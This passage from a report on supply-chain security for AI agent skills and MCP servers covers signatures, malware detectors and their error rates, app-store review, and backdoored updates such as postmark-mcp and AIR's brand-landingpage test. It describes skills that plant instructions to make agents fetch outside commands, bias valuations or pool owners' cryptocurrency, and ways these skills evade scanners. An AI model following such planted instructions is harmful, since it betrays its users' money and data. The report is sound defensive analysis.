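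For a remote server, Larkfield could sign the list of tools, and a customer's agent could stop if the list changed. That would not have exposed the stranger who bought brightstack.net, since the new server offered the same tools and could have copied the signed list. A live test would have worked better. If the registry record had contained the server's public key, the agent could have asked the server to sign a random number, which the stranger could not have done without the private key. The test would still not reveal a change the contractor made to its own code.

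Agent cards have the same limit. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) conclude in *AI Identity* that Agent2Agent's signatures protect only a card's integrity, and that no credential can guarantee what an agent will do.

### Valid signatures on harmful software

A valid signature from the expected identity shows that someone who controlled that identity's key or account signed exactly these bytes. The signer may still be dishonest or may have stolen the account. In *Signed, Sealed, Leaked*, Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues (2026) built a signed MCP tool that did its advertised job while hiding private data in its requests to a service it had permission to use.

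Criminals exploited this gap long before there were agent skills. *Certified Malware* (Kim, Kwon and Dumitraș, 2017) identified 189 samples of Windows malware with valid signatures. Many were signed with keys that belonged to legitimate publishers, and others with certificates that criminals had obtained by posing as real companies. The paper also found that copying a signature from a legitimate program onto malware could help it get past antivirus products, even though the signature didn't match the file.

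A campaign called TrojanPony used a genuine signature in a different way. The security company AIR reported on 26 November 2026 that an attacker had been publishing "improved" copies of popular skills since July. According to Zahn's *Fake Claude Code skills install a Windows password stealer*, the copies worked like the originals but also included the real Notepad++ updater under another name. When the updater ran, it loaded a malicious file from the same folder, and that file installed a program that stole passwords. The updater was unaltered and its signature was valid, but the signature didn't cover the malicious file.

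AIR counted 487 public repositories that contained the malicious files. ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) reports that 413 of these were forks, which are copies that GitHub users can make with a click, and that others were unrelated to skills, such as a fake version of a video game. The total therefore doesn't measure how many people lost passwords. One fake skill was still on skills.sh three days later, with passes from three security scanners.

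A signature over the whole folder would have helped only users who knew which signer to expect. The attacker could have signed "ponytail-improved" with a new account, and the signature would have passed every cryptographic check. A user who required the signature of ponytail's original author would have rejected the folder.

### Should marketplaces require signatures?

Supporters of a requirement can point to the 2024 attack on Ultralytics, a Python package for computer vision. Martin-Jones writes in *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support* that the project's attestations let responders audit what had happened. Two malicious releases had come through the project's own workflow, and Santos-Grueiro traces two later ones to an old token that nobody had cancelled. But this kind of attribution leads to a workflow or an account, not necessarily to a person, so a signature from hightower6eu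 would have revealed little more than ClawHub already showed.

Signing helps more with mirrors and recalls. Users of a catalogue such as SkillsMP, which copies skills from elsewhere, could check that a copy matches what the author released. A marketplace that caught a bad signer could share the name so that others could block everything from that signer. This works only if signatures are compulsory, because an attacker could otherwise strip the signature from a copy and upload it again. A determined attacker would still open new accounts, so blocking signers would slow a campaign rather than end it.

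The work involved is a reasonable objection. The OpenJS Foundation complained that trusted publishing on npm had to be set up manually for each package and that small naming errors could break it. Requiring signatures can also produce useless ones. PyPI (2024) reviewed its older signatures, made with PGP, and found many that nobody could verify. It now checks attestations at upload and rejects any that fail.

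Marketplaces could take over most of this work. ClawHub publishers already log in, so ClawHub could sign each accepted folder itself, and hobbyists wouldn't have to learn anything. Its signature would reveal changes made after upload, but not whether someone had stolen the author's account before then. It also makes sense to require build records for compiled servers, but text-only skills have no build to record.

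False reassurance is harder to fix. NVIDIA tells users that signing "does not prove a skill is safe", but a user who sees a tick may never read that. Showing the signer's name instead of a tick would at least direct attention to what the program has checked, which is who signed the skill. This would do little for users who don't recognise the name, or for agents that install skills unsupervised.

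Finally, Sigstore-style signing gives login providers power over who can publish. npm's trusted publishing started with build services from GitHub and GitLab, and GitHub also owns npm. A developer who lost a GitHub account could lose the code repository, the build service and the means of signing at once. PyPI has reduced this dependence by accepting self-hosted GitLab servers and organisations' own login systems. A hobbyist is unlikely to run either, so a marketplace that requires signatures should also accept ordinary long-lived keys, even though some owners will lose them.

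## Automated malware checks on skills and tools

A signature shows who signed a skill, but the signer may have written it to steal passwords. Marketplaces therefore also run detectors, which are programs that examine a component and report whether it looks malicious. Most of the evidence on detectors concerns skills rather than MCP servers.

### How the detectors work

The simplest detectors apply fixed rules. Each rule describes a suspicious pattern, such as a script that reads saved passwords, and assigns it a severity. The detector combines the severities of all matches into a verdict. This is usually fast, and the same file always gets the same verdict. But the rules would probably miss the instruction in the earlier example that made invoice-filer upload each invoice for "validation", because it is an ordinary English sentence.

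Other detectors combine rules with a language model. Cisco's skill-scanner puts the skill's contents into one prompt and asks the model to list security problems. The model can add problems or raise their severity, but it can't dismiss anything the rules flag, so it never removes their false alarms. But NVIDIA's SkillSpector runs its rules and several model-based checks, then has the model review all the findings and drop any it can't confirm.

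A third design has an AI agent inspect the whole package. In Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard, the agent opens and searches the files, compares SKILL.md with the scripts, and reviews its own findings. Another detector, skill-vetter, is itself a skill containing instructions for a coding agent to inspect other skills. An agent like this can consider whether a bookkeeping tool has any reason to send invoices to an unknown recipient.

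### Which marketplaces use them

Most entries in this table come from Yang and colleagues. The one for SkillsDirectory comes from Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Context Matters*.

| Marketplace | Detectors |
|---|---|
| ClawHub | Its own fixed rules, SkillSpector, AI-Infra-Guard; also VirusTotal |
| skillmd.com | Its own fixed rules, skill-scanner, SkillSpector |
| skills.sh | Gen Agent Trust Hub, Snyk Agent Scan, Socket |
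| SkillsDirectory | More than 50 fixed rules |
| SkillsMP, skills.rest | None |

The three services on skills.sh run on their makers' computers, so outsiders can't examine how they reach a verdict.

ClawHub combines its results in a system called ClawScan. As OpenClaw described it in June, an agent built on OpenAI's Codex receives the output of ClawHub's rules, VirusTotal and SkillSpector, along with the skill's metadata and moderation history. The agent then gives a verdict of Clean, Suspicious or Malicious. AI-Infra-Guard now supplies evidence too, but according to OpenClaw's documentation, it can't block a skill by itself.

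### Six detectors compared

In November 2026, Yang and colleagues published a test of six detectors on 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills from seven datasets. Marketplaces use four of the detectors. The other two, skill-vetter and the rule-based skillscan-security, had done well in earlier comparisons. In the table's results, detectors that need a language model use Qwen3.6, which anyone can download.

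| Detector | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged | Model cost per skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub's own rules | 7.4% | 0% | none |
| skillscan-security | 85.1% | 50.4% | none |
| skill-scanner, rules only | 36.1% | 12.0% | none |
| skill-scanner with model | 95.1% | 17.8% | $0.0004 |
| SkillSpector, rules only | 52.0% | 17.3% | none |
| SkillSpector with model | 68.7% | 7.0% | $0.0032 |
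| AI-Infra-Guard | 87.5% | 13.6% | $0.0047 |
| skill-vetter | 93.0% | 6.3% | $0.0012 |

No marketplace in the study had adopted skill-vetter, the detector with the best overall balance. Cost doesn't explain this, since at these prices skill-vetter could check all 85,130 skills that Yang and colleagues found on ClawHub for about $100. AI-Infra-Guard with the commercial model GPT-5.4 would cost about $47,000. Paying more didn't reliably improve the results. With GPT-5.4, skill-vetter cost 51 cents a skill and flagged 30.8% of the harmless ones. Time may matter more to a publisher waiting for approval. Scans that used a model took between 20 seconds and four and a half minutes on average, while ClawHub's rules took a twentieth of a second.

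Two detectors on ClawHub differ widely in how readily they flag skills. The site's own rules raised no false alarms but caught only 66 of the 886 malicious skills (7.4%). That is not ClawHub's overall catch rate, because the test left out ClawScan's final verdict and counted a skill as blocked only when the rules labelled it "malicious", not "suspicious". SkillSpector's published audits advise against installing 45.8% of the skills on the site.

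The test probably also overstates how well some of the detectors work, because researchers had constructed 643 of the 886 malicious skills, and scores tended to be lower on the ones collected from marketplaces. Yang and colleagues later tried skill-vetter on SkillSafetyBench, a dataset they had not used before. With the same Qwen model, it missed an average of 109 of the 154 malicious skills. *MaliciousSkillBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found a different weakness in simpler detectors that learn from labelled examples. On skills from sources not used in its training, the best of these still caught 95.6% of malicious skills, but it also flagged 62.4% of harmless ones, apparently because it had learned to treat unfamiliar skills as dangerous.

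Detectors that use a language model can also give different verdicts on the same skill. Yang and colleagues ran each detector three times. On one set of marketplace skills, AI-Infra-Guard's verdict changed between runs for 64.3% of skills and skill-vetter's for 33.3%. Overall accuracy changed little for most detectors because the changes in each direction roughly cancelled out. But a marketplace that rescans skills and keeps only the latest verdict could release a skill it had blocked earlier.

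### Why they make mistakes

Yang and colleagues examined 2,790 findings behind the false alarms. The largest group, 36%, concerned access to passwords, keys or local settings. One detector blocked clawcall, a skill that makes phone calls for the user, because it sent an access key to the ClawCall service. The service had issued that key, and the skill had to send it to log in. Another 19% were warnings that an attacker might exploit the code, but in nearly all of these cases no attacker could reach the code or the detector had misread it. In other cases the detector found a real flaw, such as an inaccurate description or an outdated dependency, but wrongly treated it as evidence of malice.

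Fixed rules usually missed attacks because they didn't detect the malicious part. Detectors with a language model usually detected it but let the skill through anyway, which accounted for between 64% and 90% of their misses, depending on the detector. For example, skill-vetter identified that a skill called project-init would download and run unchecked code, but it only advised the user to remove that step or verify the code and didn't reject the skill. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports that project-init changed the agent's settings so that every later session ran the attacker's code, even if the user never opened the skill again.

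Yang and colleagues reduced some of these errors by adding instructions to skill-vetter that addressed both kinds of mistake. On one dataset, its false alarms with GPT-5.4 fell from an average of 66 to 9 out of 150 harmless skills, and it missed fewer attacks. The change helped in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset.

People also disagree about what counts as malicious, which is a harder problem. AI-Infra-Guard found a skill that told the agent to bias its valuations of companies, but classified this as a compliance issue outside its scope. A user who bought shares based on those valuations would consider the skill malicious. Rewording a skill can also change a detector's verdict even when the skill's behaviour stays the same.

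### Why most warnings are false

Even a good detector gives mostly false warnings when malicious skills are rare. Suppose a marketplace has 10,000 skills, of which 100 are malicious. At the rates in the table, skill-vetter would catch 93 of the malicious skills, but it would also flag 6.3% of the 9,900 harmless ones, or about 624. Only 93 of its 717 warnings, roughly one in eight, would be right.

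Malicious skills may be rarer than that. In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 98,380 skills from skills.rest and SkillsMP. They used rules and a language model to flag 4,287 suspects, then ran each one in an isolated environment baited with fake keys. Two researchers reviewed the 762 that behaved suspiciously and confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of the collection. On that collection, skill-vetter would catch 146 malicious skills, miss 11 and raise about 6,188 false alarms. One warning in 43 would be correct, and at ten minutes per warning, a person would need more than 1,000 hours to check them all.

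The 0.16% is uncertain in both directions. Liu and colleagues call it a lower bound, partly because many suspects contained triggers that didn't go off during the 60-second test. Yang and colleagues, on the other hand, accepted only 95 of the 157 as malicious. Other searches found higher shares:

- *MalSkills* (2026) reports 400 confirmed malicious skills in a collection of about 150,000, or roughly 0.27%. Of these, 262 were in three registries that already ran security checks, including ClawHub and skills.sh.
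- The security company Snyk, in *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026), confirmed 76 among 3,984 skills, or 1.9%. It counted copies separately and didn't have time to review everything its scanner had flagged.

The likelihood that a warning is right therefore depends on how common malicious skills are. Koi counted 12% of skills on ClawHub as malicious during the ClawHavoc attack, and at that rate two out of three warnings from the same detector would have been right.

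The false-alarm rate may also be higher in a real marketplace than in the test. SkillSpector flagged between 7.0% and 22.2% of the harmless test skills, depending on its settings and model, yet it advises against 45.8% of the skills on ClawHub. The test rates could hold on ClawHub only if about a third of its skills were malicious, and no search has found a share close to that. If 1% are malicious, at most one in 46 of SkillSpector's warnings is correct, even if it catches every malicious skill.

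### Checking the surrounding project

Many skills are part of a larger project on GitHub, which may explain why they do something that looks dangerous. Holzbauer and colleagues tested this on a random sample of 3,000 skills that both skill-scanner and their own GPT-based detector had flagged as high risk. They could copy the repository for 2,887 of them. A language model then compared each of these skills with the project's README and a few of its code files. Only 15 of these skills, or 0.52%, still looked suspicious.

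This suggests that most of the original warnings were false, but it doesn't show that the other 2,872 skills were safe. The model read at most three code files per project, and an attacker can write a README that matches a malicious skill. Two researchers also checked a random sample of 20 flagged repositories by hand and judged all 18 still online to be harmless. A sample that small could easily contain no malicious repositories even if one in ten were malicious.

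The check cost less than one cent per skill, so marketplaces could afford to run it on every skill they flag. It works for sites such as skills.sh, which link to GitHub. The study excluded ClawHub because skills uploaded there have no repository to compare them with.

### Five skills that got through

Unit 42 looked for malicious skills on ClawHub between February and May 2026, after the site had added VirusTotal and ClawScan. It found five that ClawHub had not blocked.

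Two skills posed as assistants for TradingView, a service for charting share prices, and installed a program that steals data from Macs. They used the same kind of fake "prerequisite" as more than 300 skills in ClawHavoc, yet ClawHub's audit had passed one and shown no verdict for the other. A third skill, omnicogg, hid its malicious command in a file too large for many scanners to process. Another security company, JFrog, had exposed it in March, but users could still download it in mid-May, with a clean result from VirusTotal.

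The last two contained no conventional malware. The financial-advice skill described earlier, money-radar, steered users towards products that paid its publisher a commission. The other, letssendit, got agents to pool their owners' cryptocurrency in the publisher's wallet. The publisher could then buy a new token cheaply before the agents received any, and sell once outside buyers had pushed up the price. A detector that looks for stolen passwords or hidden downloads would find little in either skill.

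OpenClaw deleted all five skills and banned the accounts after Unit 42 reported them. The five cases show that the checks let through an attack pattern that had been public for more than three months. They aren't enough to calculate a miss rate, because Unit 42 didn't say how many skills it had examined or how many malicious ones ClawHub had blocked.

### Whether several detectors do better than one

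In theory, requiring a second detector to agree greatly reduces false alarms. Suppose the marketplace with 10,000 skills blocks only those flagged by two detectors, each as accurate as skill-vetter. If the detectors' errors were unrelated, both would flag 86 of the 100 malicious skills and only about 39 of the 9,900 harmless ones. More than two in three warnings would then be correct, instead of one in eight.

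Real detectors tend to make related mistakes. In the analysis by Yang and colleagues, access to passwords and settings was one of the two most common causes of false alarms for every detector that raised any. Detectors also miss different attacks, so requiring them to agree discards many correct warnings. Holzbauer and colleagues compared five scanners on 27,111 skills from skills.sh. At least one scanner flagged 8,402 of them, but all five agreed on only 33. A marketplace that blocked every skill flagged by any scanner would remove almost a third of them, while one that required all five to agree would remove about one in 800.

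*SkillProbe* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used the stricter approach, which blocks a skill if any one check in the first stage flags it. More than 90% of the popular ClawHub skills examined failed the audit. Either nearly all popular skills are unsafe, or the standard is too strict to help users decide what to install.

*MalSkillBench* tested combinations of detectors directly, on 3,944 malicious and 4,000 harmless skills. Guo, Jia and colleagues combined each of two strong skill detectors with a scanner for ordinary software packages and a defence against prompt injection (text that tricks an AI system into following an attacker's instructions). When a skill was blocked only if all three tools flagged it, false alarms fell to between 1.2% and 1.6% of harmless skills, but the combination caught only about 36% of malicious ones. Blocking on any warning didn't give a better balance between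 detection and false alarms than the skill detector alone. The added tools were built for other jobs, and neither could check whether a skill's actions fitted its stated purpose, so the experiment doesn't rule out a benefit from combining two good skill detectors.

Having one detector review another's evidence seems more promising than counting votes. SkillSpector's rules combined with Qwen3.6 caught more malicious skills than the rules alone and flagged fewer than half as many harmless ones. But across the three models tested, the review also cleared 109 malicious skills that the rules had blocked. ClawScan takes a similar approach with more sources of evidence. In *ClawHub Security Signals*, Koc and colleagues (2026) released data on how often three of those sources disagree, but they treat each scanner's accuracy as unknown, so the data can't show which scanner is right when they disagree.

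### What a "pass" means

A pass from some detectors should reassure a user more than a pass from others. If one skill in 100 is malicious, a pass from skill-vetter lowers the chance that a skill is malicious to about one in 1,300, at the rates in the main test. A pass from ClawHub's own rules lowers it only to one in 108, because those rules miss nearly all malicious skills. If attackers wrote skills like those in SkillSafetyBench, the chance after a pass from skill-vetter would be about one in 140.

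A marketplace can vouch only that a named version of a detector, on a given date, found nothing it was set to block in the files it read. The skill could still be unsafe, give dishonest advice, or fetch something different tomorrow. ClawHub gives users this warning about a scanner listed on its own site: "do not rely on a SAFE result as a guarantee".

Other services define "Pass" differently. *Benchmarking Utility and Security of Agent Skills* (Wang, Wang and Xu, 2026) describes SkillTester, a testing service that runs each skill through a set of risky situations. SkillTester labels a score of 100 "Pass", 80 to just under 100 "Caution", and anything lower "Risky". This definition is clear, but a "Pass" on SkillTester and a "Pass" on ClawHub come from two quite different tests.

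Marketplaces could make the labels more informative with little effort. ClawHub already reports VirusTotal's results as a count, such as "62/62 vendors flagged this skill as clean", which at least shows users what the result is based on. But when it has no count, the page shows "No VirusTotal findings", according to OpenClaw's documentation, and a user could easily take that for a clean result. "Not scanned" or "no result available" would be clearer. ClawHub is stricter about compiled Python files, which AI-Infra-Guard can't yet inspect. It rejects any skill that contains them, so users won't assume those files were checked.

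Rules that almost never flag a harmless skill are suitable for automatic blocking, even if they catch little malware, because they will affect few honest publishers. In the test, ClawHub's rules raised no false alarms on 591 harmless skills. This is encouraging, but the true false-alarm rate could still be about one in 200. A detector whose warnings are wrong seven times out of eight is better used to decide which skills a person should review first.

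## Review by the store's owner: what app stores show

Phone app stores use software to check every submission and people to judge the harder cases. Apple and Google also have some control over what people can install on their phones at all, a power ClawHub doesn't have over its users' computers.

### How an app reaches a phone

Suppose Larkfield turns invoice-filer into a phone app. It first opens a developer account, which means proving its identity and paying Apple $99 a year or Google $25 once. It then uploads the app, and the store's programs and reviewers look for malware, false descriptions and breaches of the store's rules. If the app passes, customers can install it. When the app first tries to use the camera to photograph an invoice, the phone asks the customer for permission.

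If the store rejects the app, Larkfield has few other ways to reach iPhone users, because in most countries they can install apps only from Apple's store. Android users can sideload apps, which means installing them from outside an official store, such as from a website, as well as from official stores.

The safety of phones is poor evidence that review alone works, because some of the protection comes from other measures. Both operating systems run each app in a sandbox, which keeps it away from other apps' files even if a reviewer made a mistake. Android also has a built-in malware scanner, Play Protect. Google reports that in 2025 the scanner identified 27 million new malicious apps from outside Google Play, which the store's reviewers don't check. Google also reports that it blocked 266 million attempts to install risky apps that asked for sensitive permissions and came from sources such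 as browsers and messaging apps.

For *Jekyll on iOS* (2013), Wang, Lu and colleagues tested Apple's review and sandbox together by submitting an app with a deliberate flaw. Apple approved it, and they then used the flaw to rearrange the app's approved code into an attack on their own test phones. Despite the sandbox, the app could take photos and send email without the user's knowledge. Apple has changed both defences since then, but a reviewer still can't observe behaviour that begins only after approval.

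Review matters most for catching dishonest apps that need no special access. A calculator app, for example, can trick people into a $10 weekly subscription without leaving its sandbox or asking for a permission.

### What the companies' totals show

Apple's *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026) and Google's report cover the same year.

| In 2025 | Apple's App Store | Google Play |
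|---|---|---|
| Blocked before release | over 2 million of 9.1 million submissions | over 1.75 million apps |
| Developer accounts closed | 193,000 | over 80,000 |
| Fake or spam ratings and reviews blocked | nearly 195 million | 160 million |

The $2.2 billion in Apple's title comes from payment checks, such as spotting stolen credit cards, not from reviewing apps. Many rejections have little to do with crime. Apple attributes 443,000 rejections to privacy violations, 371,000 to copying, spam or misleading users, and 22,000 to hidden features. More than a million were for other reasons. A developer who fails twice before fixing a problem may add two rejections to the total.

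The trend is no easier to interpret. According to Mobile Marketing Reads' *Google blocked 1.75 million policy-violating apps and banned 80,000 developers*, Google banned 333,000 developer accounts in 2023, 158,000 in 2024 and 80,000 in 2025. Google credits its protections with discouraging attackers. That may be right, since Google Play introduced stricter identity checks in 2023, but bans would also fall if Google had become worse at spotting bad accounts. Apple also presents its figures as a success, although its rejections rose slightly from the nearly 2 million that Apple (2025) reported for 2024.

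Neither company's totals measure how many harmful apps got through review. An outside team could estimate that by examining a random sample of the apps on sale. The closest figure in Apple's report covers only the apps Apple caught. It removed nearly 59,000 apps for "bait-and-switch" changes, meaning that they had passed review as ordinary games or utilities and their developers then altered them to commit financial fraud.

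Independent studies are older but provide more information about what app review misses. *How Did That Get In My Phone?* (Kotzias, Caballero and Bilge, 2021) uses a security company's records from 12 million Android devices in 2019. It counts both malware and nuisance software as unwanted apps. Google Play supplied most installations of unwanted apps (67%) because it supplied most installations overall (87%). Other app markets supplied 5.7% of all installations but over 10% of the unwanted ones, so an installation from one of those markets was more than twice as likely to be unwanted as one from Google Play.

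Apple's review has missed fraud even in prominent apps. In 2021 The Washington Post examined the 1,000 highest-earning apps on the App Store and judged nearly 2% to be scams, which had taken an estimated $48 million from customers. That rate doesn't apply to the whole store, since a successful scam is more likely to reach the list, but these were the apps Apple had most reason to examine.

### Android's developer verification

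Google is extending identity checks to developers who don't use its store. In *A new layer of security for certified Android devices*, Frey (2025) compared the plan to an airport ID check, which is separate from bag screening. Google confirms who the developer is but doesn't review the app.

A developer has to register each app with Google. Full verification requires government identification and a $25 fee, according to Slashdot's *Google Will Launch Android App Verification Requirement Globally In January 2027* (2026). Students and hobbyists can skip both if they share their apps with no more than 50 devices.

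Google's developer verification rule for Android took effect on 30 September 2026 in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand. Google had originally planned to cover every app installed on a certified Android device in those countries, but the first stage applied only to seven participating stores, including Google Play and Samsung's Galaxy Store. *Android developer verification will reach every install source* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the worldwide rollout starts with the same seven stores in January 2027 and extends to every other source over several months.

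People can still install unregistered apps. According to *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here* (Keverenge, 2026), they must first turn on an option in the developer settings, confirm their identity, restart the phone and wait 24 hours. The delay is meant to interrupt scammers who pressure victims over the phone. Developers who install an app from a computer with Android's debugging tool don't have to wait.

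Google's security argument for identity checks is that repeat offenders can return under a new name after Google removes an app. Frey also cites a Google analysis that found over 50 times more malware from "internet-sideloaded sources" than on Google Play. But Google Play reviews apps as well as checking identities, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of identity checks. It also gives little evidence about F-Droid, a store for open-source apps, because Google's examples of internet sideloading are browsers and messaging apps.

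F-Droid, one of the rule's main critics, distributes apps by many independent volunteers and says it can't take over their apps' identities or force them to register. Android Authority quotes its warning that the rule "will end the F-Droid project" in its present form. Google has since published a guide for open-source registries and built a way for stores to register apps on a developer's behalf. These reduce the paperwork but don't help a volunteer who refuses to deal with Google or has stopped answering email. F-Droid was still operating in September, when *F-Droid's biggest update in a decade is coming despite Google's sideloading crackdown* (Mehta, 2026) reported on its plans for version 2.0.

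Keep Android Open, a campaign against the rule, argues that malware authors can register while dissidents often can't do so safely. It also objects that the procedure for installing unregistered apps depends on Google Play Services, which Google can change without updating the operating system.

Registered apps now account for over 99% of Android installations, according to Google, so disruption for the average user is unlikely. The figure is weak evidence about small developers, since thousands of rarely used apps could fit into the remaining 1%. It also doesn't show whether malware has fallen. Data from the four countries should eventually provide better evidence, especially if Google publishes how often banned developers return.

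### The cost of a single gatekeeper

A company that controls installation can also charge for it. For years, Apple and Google kept 30% of most digital sales in their stores, or 15% for smaller developers. In August 2020, Epic Games added its own payment option to Fortnite. Apple and Google removed the game from their stores, and Epic sued them both.

Apple won most of its case in 2021. The judge accepted that Apple's control over installation had security benefits, but ordered the company to let developers direct customers to other ways of paying. Apple allowed this in 2024 but charged up to 27% on those purchases. In April 2025 the judge held Apple in contempt and banned the charge. An appeals court upheld the contempt finding that December but left open the possibility of some fee.

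Google lost to Epic before a jury in December 2023. In 2024, the court ordered Google to carry rival stores inside Google Play and give them access to its catalogue of apps. Google could still screen the rival stores for security, but had to prove its requirements were strictly necessary. In November 2025, the two companies proposed a settlement that would change parts of the order and cap many fees at 9% or 20%.

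The EU's Digital Markets Act has required Apple and Google to allow rival app stores since March 2024. It also lets them take security measures that are strictly necessary and proportionate. In April 2025 the European Commission fined Apple €500 million for preventing developers from freely telling customers about cheaper offers elsewhere.

Governments also pressure stores that control installation. Apple and Google removed a Russian opposition voting app in September 2021 after the authorities threatened their local staff. In October 2025 Apple removed ICEBlock, an app for reporting sightings of US immigration agents, after the US attorney general demanded it. Android users in Russia could still sideload the voting app, but iPhone users had no comparable way to install either app.

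Store owners reply that letting phones install apps from other sources exposes people who can't judge the risk. Apple says it blocked 28,000 illegitimate apps on pirate stores in 2025, and 2.9 million attempts in one month to install or launch illicitly distributed apps. This is a good argument for checking apps from every source, but a weaker one for letting the checker also take a share of sales. Apple's practice in the EU shows the two can be separated. It screens apps for malware there even when a rival store sells them, although it warns that this narrower check is less able to stop scams.

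### What AI companies check in their own directories

AI companies have begun to review components in a similar way. Anthropic's directory lists connectors, its name for MCP servers that work with Claude, its AI system. OpenAI's directory lists plugins for ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex. These plugins can contain skills, MCP connections or both. Novaknown's *Anthropic Sold Small Teams Claude Add-ons and Kept the Malware Check* (2026) describes the closest Microsoft example, its marketplace of extensions for the code editor VS Code.

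| Directory | Before listing | After listing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, "Community" connectors | Automatic scan for policy compliance | Developer can change the tools |
| Anthropic, "Verified" connectors | The same scan, then a working test of each tool | Developer can change the tools |
| OpenAI plugins | Automated checks, then review | Server changes go live after automated checks; changed skills need a new upload |
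| Microsoft's VS Code extensions | Malware scan and signature | Microsoft can block an extension and uninstall it |

Microsoft promises the most, partly because an extension is a fixed file that Microsoft can scan and sign, whereas most connectors are remote services. Anthropic tells users that its Verified label "isn't a security audit". It chooses which connectors to test partly by how useful they seem, so a connector may be labeled Community only because few people need it. Claude can suggest any connector in the directory during a chat, including Community ones.

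Anthropic's directory policy contains rules that a phone store wouldn't need. A component's text must not contain hidden instructions, interfere with Claude's use of other tools or tell Claude to fetch instructions from elsewhere. The policy also bans paid product placement and, in most cases, tools that transfer money. Those bans would have covered money-radar and letssendit, the two skills Unit 42 found on ClawHub that contained no conventional malware, if a reviewer had recognised what the skills did.

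In the same policy, Anthropic promises "initial and ongoing reviews", but under its developer terms it is "not obligated to monitor" what developers list. Listing is free, so Anthropic earns no commission from approving a connector, whereas Apple earns one from many apps.

### Is the malware scan only for Enterprise customers?

Novaknown reports that Anthropic checks Claude add-ons for malware only if a company pays for its Enterprise plan, which requires at least 20 seats. Companies on the smaller Team plan can use the same add-ons but have to inspect the files themselves.

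Anthropic's *Get started with skill and plugin scanning* confirms the restriction for skills and plugins that people upload to their organisation. The scan returns a pass, a warning or a fail, usually within two minutes. It blocks anything that fails unless an authorised person overrides the result. Enterprise customers pay nothing extra for the scan.

Novaknown's claim is too broad because Anthropic performs "basic automated review" on every plugin before listing it in its public directory. That description doesn't mention a malware scan, and the review doesn't protect a Team customer who uploads a skill from outside the directory.

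Even on the Enterprise plan, the scan doesn't cover MCP servers, skills that were in the organisation before someone turned the scan on, or organisations with certain privacy settings, including those set up for US health data. A hospital could therefore pay for the most expensive plan and still have to check every skill itself. Anthropic's *Skills for enterprise* adds that the scan doesn't cover skills uploaded through the developer API.

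Cost might explain the restriction, since scans with a commercial language model can be expensive. But Anthropic stores its results, so it doesn't have to pay for a full scan each time someone uploads the same skill. Extending the scan to small companies would probably help them more than another warning to read the code, because they are the least likely to employ someone who can read it.

### When the component is text or a remote service

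Identity checks transfer easily from apps to skills, but they would deter some attackers more than others. The ClawHavoc uploads of 31 January came from seven accounts. At Android's price, registering all seven would have cost $175, which is trivial for a criminal group. Finding seven usable government IDs would have been harder, and a ban would have forced the group to find more.

App stores' control over installation hardly carries over to AI agents and tools. A user can add a connector to Claude by entering its web address, whether or not Anthropic has listed it, and can copy a skill as a folder of text. A company can restrict what its staff install, but no AI company controls skills the way Apple controls iPhone apps. This limits how much a directory owner can charge or censor, but it also lets rejected components reach users.

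The largest loss is the protection the phone itself provides. An app without permission to read the contacts can't read them, whatever its developer claims. Connectors rely more on the developer's word. Anthropic requires each tool to carry a label stating whether it only reads data or can also change it, and Claude can run a "read-only" tool without asking the user each time. If a developer labels a tool that deletes files as read-only, the user may never see a prompt. The working test could expose the false label, but Community connectors don't go through that test.

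Review before release also works less well for a remote service. Apple's reviewers and Larkfield's customers receive the same app, and Apple normally reviews each new version. Reviewers of a remote server have no such fixed copy. OpenAI's automated checks on updates may catch a new or reworded tool, but not a change in how the server handles customers' data.

A remote server can also behave differently for the reviewer. Anthropic requires developers to supply a test account, so a dishonest operator knows which account the reviewer will use. Directory owners could reduce this risk by testing again later with ordinary accounts that the operator can't recognise. That would catch servers that give users bad results, but not one that works properly while secretly keeping a copy of the data.

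## Updates, hijacked accounts and recalls: what package registries show

A marketplace checks one version of a component, but the publisher, or an attacker who has taken over the publisher's account, can release another the next day. npm and PyPI have dealt with such releases for years, and agent components now have the same problem.

### Three components that changed after people trusted them

Postmark sends email for businesses. In September 2025 a developer with no connection to the company uploaded an npm package called postmark-mcp, an MCP server that let agents send email through Postmark. Postmark, which had not published its own server on npm, says the impostor built trust over 15 versions. Version 1.0.16 then added one line that sent a hidden copy of every email to an outside address.

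Koi, which exposed the backdoor, wrote that such a tool can be legitimate "for months" before it turns malicious. It also guessed that about 300 organisations were leaking 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day, assuming that a fifth of the 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use. But The Hacker News (2025) dates the package's upload to 15 September and counts 1,643 downloads in total, while ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates the backdoored version, 1.0.16, to 17 September. On those dates, the package was legitimate for only two days, and the weekly download figure Koi used was close to the package's total.

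In June 2026 AIR, which later reported the TrojanPony campaign, tested the same weakness with a skill called brand-landingpage, which offered to build a web page using Google's design tool Stitch. According to The Hacker News (2026), AIR got the skill into a GitHub collection with about 36,000 stars and advertised it on Instagram. The skill's setup link pointed to a domain AIR owned, which at first led to Google's real documentation, and none of the detectors AIR tried flagged the skill. After people had installed it, AIR replaced the page with instructions to download and run a script. The script only sent AIR the user's email address.

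*Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) quotes the skill's instructions to the agent, which were to treat the documentation as "the ground truth", install whatever was missing and spare the user the technical details. An honest guide to a new tool could contain the same words, so a detector could flag little except the domain.

AIR bases its claim to have reached about 26,000 agents on the script's reports. Nobody has confirmed that number, and AIR was launching a managed skill marketplace at the time. The method is better established, since another security company, Trail of Bits, had bypassed ClawHub's detector, Cisco's scanner and all three scanners on skills.sh three weeks earlier. AIR also counted more than 17,800 public add-ons that draw instructions from unverified outside sources, according to SiliconANGLE, though many of those sources may be ordinary documentation.

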